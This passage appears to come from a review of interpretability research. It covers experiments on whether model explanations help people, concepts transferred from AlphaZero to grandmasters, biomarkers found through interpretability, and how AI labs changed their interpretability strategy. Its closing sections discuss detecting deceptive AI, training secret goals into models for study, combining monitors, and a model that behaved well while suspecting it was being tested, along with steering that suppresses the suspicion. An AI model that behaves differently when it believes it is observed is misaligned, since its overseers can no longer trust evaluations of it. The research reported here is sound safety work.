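In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 1,250 people to one of these four versions or to a group without a model. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the real price. The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, an invented apartment, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula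 prices the invented one at 1,516,000 dollars because it adds 350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how few people live there.

People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights, so transparency helped only when the model was small.

Seeing the formula did not lead people to follow the model's predictions more closely. People with the visible two-input model strayed from its predictions as much as people with the hidden eight-input model did, although they reported slightly more confidence in theirs. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it.

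People who could see the model's weights corrected its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not. The published statistics imply a modest effect, an average difference of about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million. The two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. People without a model came closer to the actual price than people with one.

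Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why visible weights did harm.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people who saw the weights correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, nearer the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction; half got a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no with it |

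The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far for the visible two-input model as for the hidden eight-input one, and labelling the predictions as a human expert's made no difference either.

The harm persisted in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step. That step had been a possible cause, because people who can predict the model well write down a price that is too high and may then stick to it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation, with people too busy with the weights to notice the strange layout. The warning's success fits that idea, as does the third experiment, where people studied each apartment before seeing any weights. But nobody measured attention.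 A visible sum might also make a high price look justified, and a warning would weaken that impression too.

These results don't refute Rudin's preference for simple models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the formula, noticed how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and used this to design test cases where the model would go wrong. The weights helped people looking for a fault, as the graphs in the pneumonia model did, but hindered people pricing apartments.

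### Explanations of older classifiers

Hase and Bansal studied small neural networks that were too complex to show in full. One classified excerpts from film reviews, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They tested five explanation methods on 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions.

Two methods showed a clear benefit. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's behaviour around a single input, raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from about 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). Explanations that showed a similar example raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points from about 63% (interval 1 to 18). Either gain could still be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant even if no method worked. Most of the intervals for the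 other 18 comparisons were wide enough to include a gain of ten points, so those results don't rule out a benefit.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Asking people whether they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its output.

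A year later, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested saliency maps and similar heatmaps of images. They gathered data from 1,150 people online and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five images with the network's answers, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images that had no heatmaps. They did this three times. The score for a method was

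$\text{utility} = \dfrac{\text{accuracy after training with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}},$

combined over the three rounds, so a useless method scores about 1.

Heatmaps helped most with a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. By the last round, people trained with GradCAM correctly predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for people trained without heatmaps, and GradCAM's overall utility score was 1.34. For a network that sorted leaves into two plant families, the best methods scored 1.13. For a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, all six methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00.

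Unfaithfulness doesn't seem to explain why heatmaps failed to help with foxes. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the marked pixels and recording how far the network's confidence fell, and the fox heatmaps did no worse than the others. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues think the fox heatmaps failed because they show people where to look but not what to look for. A mark on a fox's ears doesn't reveal whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. Heatmaps also helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, so some other difference between foxes, leaves and dogs could explain the pattern.

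### Explanations that language models write

Language models can generate written explanations that include what a heatmap leaves out. For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

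The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence rose far more than their accuracy, although Hong and Roth's abstract describes a consistent improvement.

Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the new question. In other cases, a vivid detail misled people. One volunteer read that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers dangerous.

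Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied whether people can catch a model's mistakes. They showed 125 high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could earn a bonus for judging correctly. The table shows the shares of wrong answers that participants accepted, derived from the published figures.

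| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table only partly supports this. The full reasoning made people much more willing to accept right answers but hardly more willing to accept wrong ones, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. Only two-sided arguments noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the difference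 between 54% and 60% could be due to chance.

Participants rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. As in Hase and Bansal's study, ratings were poor predictors of how well people did.

### Language models in place of people

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly ask language models to make the predictions. This can work for narrow tasks. In *C²R* (2026), three people used descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features to predict when the features would be active, and GPT-5-mini agreed with 97.3% of their predictions. A language model agreed with people only about 60% of the time on Hong and Roth's broader questions. Explanations improved language models' predictions by around 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the model, so a study without people would have found a large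 benefit.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a language model can do well on these tests without using the explanation. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on examples, half of which the classifiers got wrong. Given only the task and the names of the categories, the models scored above 70% on several datasets, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations only slightly improved the scores. People can also do well without using an explanation. For example, participants in the study by Popowski and colleagues predicted how a social media algorithm would rank posts because it ranked them much as they would.

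One remedy is to replace category names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues then wrote a sham explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for, such as surgeons. It outperformed all the real methods they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the classifier recognises a surgeon.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict how the trained models would behave in altered situations. The explanations improved the weaker models' predictions but worsened those of the stronger models, which had less to gain and were misled by confident claims that were often wrong.

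### What a failure to help shows

An explanation may fail to help because it is false, or because it is true but doesn't address the question people have to answer. The visible weights in the apartment experiments were the model itself, so no explanation could have been more faithful. They showed how the model got to 1.5 million dollars, but not what a buyer would pay for a third bathroom. Similarly, according to one of Hase and Bansal's explanations, the word "bittersweet" was enough to make a film review count as positive. The students had to predict what would happen when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", which the explanation did not cover.

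Sometimes explanations fail to help because of how the test is designed. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment studied 16 examples and could not look back at them, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. On one type of question, Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 82% of the time without explanations, which left little room for improvement. Nearly all the participants in these studies were students or lay people who spent a short time with a model, unlike the chess grandmasters whom researchers taught concepts from a network.

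A fixed set of questions also can't measure whether people find faults that nobody expected. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead gave people 30 minutes to explore a news classifier and asked open questions, such as which features were associated with its mistakes. This is closer to how engineers look for faults, but harder to score.

People may not make better decisions even when they have a good explanation and are tested fairly. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model but no better at using it. If understanding is success in use, as Páez holds, they understood the model well enough to predict it but not to make better decisions with it. Good decisions also require attention, knowledge of the subject and a sensible level of confidence, which an explanation of the model doesn't have to provide. A failed simulation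 test is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than a failure to improve decisions, provided the explanation covers what people are tested on.

### Explanations for a particular person

Some researchers define an explanation relative to its audience. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions from software engineering and combines them into one, in which an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of something, where the person represents a particular group and has a context and a goal. In the paper's example, a man can't get coffee from a smart machine and later receives a message that it was being cleaned. The message explains the failure to him, but it wouldn't explain it to a technician who already knew about the cleaning and wanted to know why it had started at breakfast time.

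On this definition, GradCAM gave people explanations of the husky network but perhaps not of the fox network, even if its heatmaps described both equally well. Erasmus and colleagues would say it explained both networks or neither, because they distinguish explaining something from getting someone to understand it.

The definition also doesn't require the information to be true. If we measure understanding by prediction, even the imitation of the bank's network that used income instead of postcodes would count as an explanation wherever income and postcode are correlated.

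Leue and colleagues respond by adding to their definition that the information must be "provably correct" and contribute measurably to understanding. They acknowledge that an explanation doesn't strictly have to meet these conditions, but they consider explanations based on false information undesirable.

Requiring proof is realistic for the systems they have in mind, which engineers build from explicit models. For trained networks, researchers have produced useful proofs only in small cases, so the stricter definition would exclude nearly every heatmap and written account, as well as the simplified imitations that Páez recommends. A looser definition would require only that the information has passed tests of faithfulness on the network itself. Experiments with people can't replace those tests. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and others in which people who saw a single response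 trusted it as much with an unfaithful explanation as with a genuine one.

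## Experiments in which experts learn from a model

In most tests of explanations, ordinary users try to predict a model's output or catch its mistakes. When a model is better than any human at its task, experts might instead learn something from it. Researchers have tried this most directly with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the program was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not yet have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

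Schut and colleagues had some reason to expect such concepts. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the related program AlphaGo surprised both Lee and the commentators with its now-famous move 37. Chess players already study programs' games and evaluations of positions, but they interpret them in terms they already know. The researchers wanted a method that didn't start from human terms.

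### Extracting chess concepts

AlphaZero consists of a network and a search program. The network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. The search program uses these outputs to explore many possible continuations before choosing a move.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they took the continuation that the search preferred in some position and a worse one that it had also explored. They then looked for a list of numbers $v$ that solves

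$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every step } t,$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are one layer's activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse continuation. The quantity $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present, so the concept has to be at least as strong at every step of the better continuation. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, keeps most of them at zero. (A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working search also has to exclude that answer, for instance by requiring a minimum difference.)

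Suppose a layer has three neurons. After one move, their activations are (3, 1, 2) in the better continuation and (1, 1, 4) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (4, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Multiplying each activation by the matching entry in $v = (1, 0, 0)$ and adding the results gives the better continuation the higher score both times, 3 to 1 after one move and 4 to 2 after two, so the first neuron alone could stand for the concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality.

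To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. This produced many candidates, but some were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each candidate, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan fitted the concept. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to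 the concept.

The second filter tested whether a concept was new. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each $v$ from the main directions in which the activations vary during grandmasters' games, and again from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2% of the original ones. The filter is a reasonable way to avoid arguing about what counts as new, but it only measures what happens in human games, and grandmasters might understand an idea that they rarely get a chance to use.

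### Testing the grandmasters

The four players all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

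| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also reports that this player's score rose from 38% to 44%.

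Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's continuations and 47% afterwards. All four improved, but this would happen one time in 16 if each player were equally likely to get better or worse. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be significant, but by a much narrower margin.

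A bigger weakness is that the study describes no human control group. Grandmasters who had just seen a dozen surprising moves may have looked harder for surprising moves in the next set, regardless of which concept the moves illustrated. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think elite players are less susceptible because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers made that comparison for the AI students but not for the people. They had only four players, each with little time, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

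### What the players could say

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual values, and still stand better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

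Players could explain individual moves. One grandmaster wrote that a quiet queen move in another puzzle for this concept stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared an advance that was "not natural". But the study doesn't report any player stating the idea that connected the puzzles. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the concepts themselves, and they describe this one vaguely, as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that it may be unclear exactly what the example positions have in common.

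If understanding is a skill, as Páez holds, the players may have gained some understanding that they cannot put into words. Someone who wants an explanation that people can state and check would say that the researchers have found good teaching material but not yet the concept. The result also lends little support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network, because the filters discarded nearly all the candidates before anyone saw them.

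### From a model to a medical hypothesis

Chess players can check an idea from AlphaZero by playing it out, since they and the program follow the same rules. Biologists who find a pattern in a network have to check whether it reflects anything about living things.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an early 2026 study of Pleiades, a network with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente built and trained on human DNA, including the loose fragments that circulate in blood. A classifier that used Pleiades' activations could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's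 to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, but not to fragment length.

The researchers then set the network aside and built a simple logistic regression from measurements of fragment length. They kept 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements taken from 81 people. They tested this model on 25 people from a separate study and compared it with similar models based on other measurements. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

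| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The test of the simple model didn't depend on the autoencoder, so people could still use fragment length to predict who has Alzheimer's even if the autoencoder's features were artefacts. But the intervals overlap too much to show that fragment length works better than methylation. The combined model did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease, so the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's.

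Goodfire's researchers acknowledge what they call an "interpretability-to-biology gap". The network may use fragment length because the disease changes it or because of how the samples were collected, and only laboratory work can determine which. They describe their contribution as choosing which hypothesis to test first. Another Goodfire page, *Life Sciences*, calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large network trained for general use), but a test on 25 people is weak evidence for calling it major.

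Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a much larger study, on sudden cardiac death, in *Nature* in June 2026. They trained and tested a network on more than 440,000 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports that the network classed 2.2% of the Swedish patients as high-risk, and that this group's rate of sudden cardiac death was 7.0% a year. Doctors now rely mainly on how much blood the heart ejects with each beat, which identifies a group with a rate of 4.6% a year. The team also tested the network on thousands of patients from the United States and Taiwan, according to HospiMedica's *AI Detects Hidden ECG Marker of Sudden Cardiac Death*.

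To find out what the network responded to, the researchers had a second network generate realistic heartbeats and alter them step by step so that the predicted risk rose. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the altered heartbeats showed known warning signs and a new one, a slurred end to the main spike in one of the recording's channels. The researchers hypothesise that the slur reflects disorganised electrical conduction, which could set off a fatal rhythm. The tests in other countries support the network's predictions, but they don't test this hypothesis. Testing it would require examining how signals travel through the hearts of patients with the slur.

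### When readable features mislead

Researchers can also find sensible-looking biology in a network without getting a reliable hypothesis from it. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. The sparse autoencoders produced more than 107,000 features, which reflected much that biologists already know, such as which proteins interact and which genes belong to the same process. But Kendiukhov found little sign that the networks represent which genes control which others. Even with data from several tissues, such signs appeared for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off.

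*Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* traced how features in the same two networks affect one another, then compared the resulting circuits with laboratory experiments in which biologists had suppressed particular genes. In two cell types, the circuits predicted the results at most 0.35 percentage points better than a baseline, and the effect sizes they predicted were essentially unrelated to the real ones. Intervening on a network shows what causes what inside the network, but these networks had learned from records of which genes are active together, and genes can be active together without either controlling the other.

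Another model gave better results, perhaps because its task was closer to the question biologists were asking. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* studied a network that uses only the DNA sequence to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in one type of stem cell. Its predictions were accurate on sequences not used in training. The researchers extracted rules from it about how short DNA patterns and other patterns near them affect binding. The binding also helped predict which stretches of DNA activate genes.

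*From Observation to Insight* (2026) reviews this mixed record and concludes that interpretability research "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Philosophers disagree about how much of an obstacle that is.

### Understanding the world by means of a model

Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that neuroscientists face a trade-off between models that predict well and models that help them understand the brain. Older models of how brain activity controls arm movements were inaccurate but simple enough for scientists to understand. Neural networks predict the movements better, but their equations, if written out, would be nonlinear and have far more terms.

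Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand something else. They accept that a more accurate model may be harder to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and they can combine what they learn from a network with results from other methods. Neuroscientists might therefore learn more from a complicated model than from a simple one, as long as they can interpret it at all.

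The Alzheimer's study fits this description, since researchers got a usable idea from Pleiades even though nobody understands all 7 billion of its weights. For Crook and Kästner, people who understand a phenomenon can roughly predict it, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how one would. Fragment length helps with prediction, but so far it doesn't explain how the disease develops or how anyone might change its course.

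Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists often lack evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, a problem Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Sullivan does not consider opacity the main obstacle to understanding, and Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, quotes Sullivan's claim that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". The pneumonia model was readable but still had link uncertainty, since its asthma graph could not show why asthmatic patients survived more often.

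Opacity and link uncertainty are harder to separate when nobody knows which link needs evidence, because opacity can then prevent scientists from reducing the uncertainty. Removing the opacity doesn't supply the missing evidence, but it can show scientists what to test. Goodfire's researchers could test fragment length on new patients only after they found that the classifier relied on it. Before that, they could test the accuracy of its predictions, but they had no particular biological claim to investigate.

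Beisbart tries to reconcile the optimists and the sceptics by asking what "providing understanding" means. Suppose a network correctly forecasts a thunderstorm. The scientists who use it understand why the storm happened only if they

- have an explanation, free of irrelevant information,
- which is correct, at least in its main points,
- accept it,
- can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different conditions, and
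- are justified in accepting it.

Beisbart argues that a network's forecast rarely gives scientists all this. The network would have to contain an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does, so they can neither accept the explanation nor reason with it. Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that successful networks contain explanations, the forecasters can't use one until somebody finds it.

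But Beisbart thinks scientists can still use a network to infer information relevant to an explanation, as part of a longer investigation, and that this is mostly what the optimists mean. In the heart study, a doctor who only reads off a patient's risk doesn't learn why the patient is in danger. Researchers who notice the slurred spike and propose a cause have a candidate explanation, and they would meet Beisbart's conditions if further experiments justified it.

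### Post hoc explanations as scientific evidence

All these medical and biological findings came from post hoc methods, which critics such as Rudin distrust. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, answers that critics judge these methods only by how well they match the network, whereas scientists also care how well they match the world. Oh distinguishes the phenomenon $f$, the network $h$ and the post hoc approximation $p$. When all three give numbers for a case $x$, the errors are related by

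$|p(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; |p(x) - h(x)| + |h(x) - f(x)|.$

If the approximation is close to the network and the network is close to the truth, the approximation must be fairly close to the truth. But the approximation can also be close to the truth without matching the network. Suppose a patient's real risk is 10%, the network estimates 14%, and a simple rule that approximates the network estimates 11%. The rule's estimate is 3 percentage points from the network's but only 1 point from the real risk.

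This comparison covers only the numbers, not the reasons behind them. A rule that copied the pneumonia models' asthma pattern would have fitted both the models and the hospital records but suggested a false cause. Oh therefore doesn't accept a post hoc explanation alone as support for a scientific claim. On Oh's account, understanding comes from combining the model's behaviour, the explanation method, knowledge of the subject and empirical tests, and the explanation only has to be true within limits that the researchers state. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than chance, such as those that failed the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues.

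Oh compares post hoc methods with human experts, who often make good decisions but then give reasons that don't match what they paid attention to. People accept the experts' judgement because of their track record. This comparison gives more support for trusting a grandmaster's moves than for trusting the grandmaster's explanation of them, but scientists who use post hoc methods want the explanation.

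Oh's defence relies mostly on empirical tests. If fragment length keeps predicting Alzheimer's in larger groups of patients, that will support the hypothesis, but the support would be just as strong if somebody had guessed it. The post hoc method's contribution was to pick this hypothesis out of a great many. To find out whether such methods pick well, researchers would need to know whether the hypotheses they produce survive testing more often than those biologists get from the literature or from simple statistics on the same data. A few published successes can't show this, because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished.

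## Reports from AI laboratories that use interpretability

AI laboratories can test the usefulness of interpretability in ways that outside scientists can't, because they have the weights of the most capable models and can study those models before release. Two of the best-known interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have changed their aims since 2025. Both once hoped to work out everything that happens inside a model, but they now choose work mainly by whether it could soon make AI safer.

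### The original aim

Anthropic's interpretability team long followed a research agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", as team member Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team planned to split a network into parts that people could understand, then describe how the parts produce its behaviour, an approach researchers call reverse-engineering.

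In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted an equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which developers would use to check a new model for a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. They would try to correct any they found with further training, then scan the model again. He argued that testing a model's behaviour is a poor way to look for deception, and compared it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

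Amodei thought recent progress made the plan realistic. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so this could be 3% or less of the total. Researchers had also begun to trace how features combine. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which led the model to answer "Austin". In one exercise, a team hid a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

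In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also strongly expected a true "MRI for AI", reliable even for very advanced models, within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted companies to spend more on interpretability. He also wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability research more time.

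### Can anyone summarise a terabyte?

A month later, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the original aim was probably out of reach. They regard large networks as complex systems, in which many weak connections jointly produce the behaviour. They see no more reason to explain a model neuron by neuron than to forecast the weather by following every molecule.

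Their main argument is that an advanced model is probably too large to compress into an explanation a person can keep in mind. Its weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can remember takes up about a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where accidents often happen.

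They add that the research has produced little in more than a decade. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about length is a strong objection to describing a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one to short explanations of single decisions. "The score was low mainly because of the postcode" could be true of one applicant to the bank, even though it would not allow anyone to replace the bank's network with a smaller one. Researchers could also write a very long account of a model and look up only the part they need, as biologists do with the human genome. But they would have to know which part to look up, and they might not think to check the parts that cover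 unusual cases.

Amodei had already written that interpretability is not all or nothing, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. Cammarata replies differently, arguing that neurons are readable, even in models with up to trillions of weights, though for the largest models this finding is still preliminary. James Henry, who writes about AI monitoring, points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that Cammarata describes his essay's one graph from a trillion-weight model as "a hand-picked slice" and says that full audits at that scale have not begun. Even if the finding holds, millions of readable neurons would be a better reply to the complaint about past failures than to the complaint about length.

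Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken those patterns to change what a model does. They also note that MRI scans show blood flow in regions of the brain but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so Amodei's MRI comparison may suit their approach better than his.

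### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small network does clock arithmetic, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He used to believe interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but rejected this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to arguments like Amodei's. He later told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead.

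Nanda still thinks an unreliable method can be worth using alongside others. In a passage Henry quotes, Nanda writes that interpretability adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated" from other methods, meaning its mistakes are largely independent of theirs. Suppose one monitor checks what a model writes and misses 20% of dangerous actions, and another checks its activations and misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the second monitor catches only actions that the first also catches, together they still miss 20%.

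*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025) announced what the team called a strategic pivot. The team now tries to directly solve problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). It chooses problems that suit its members' skills, then measures progress on a proxy task, which has a measurable result and stands in for the real problem. For example, nobody has a list of released models with secret goals, but researchers can train a secret goal into a model and count how often an investigator finds it.

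The team also advocates "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, and inventing a new method only when those have failed. The team's own results with sparse autoencoders, a more complicated method, were disappointing. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

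Under this approach, researchers can still start projects out of curiosity, but they should begin in a setting that is likely to be useful, limit the time they spend exploring, and finish by testing what they learned on a proxy task. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

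Nanda began a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with case studies that had influenced him, including Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Anthropic's report on the model, cited by Henry, it never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. But in more than 80% of them its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

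Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some of these were very simple to find. The researchers could give the model the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario", then the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and subtract one set of activations from the other:

$d = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}$

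To steer the model away from the suspicion, they subtract a multiple of this difference while the model works:

$h_{\text{steered}} = h - \alpha d$

Here $h$ is the model's activation at some point in the scenario and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If two neurons have activations (3, 1) for the fictional sentence and (1, 1) for the real one, their difference $d$ is (2, 0). With $\alpha = 1$, an activation of (2.5, 4) during a scenario becomes (0.5, 4). Only the first neuron's activation changes, because only that neuron distinguished the two sentences.

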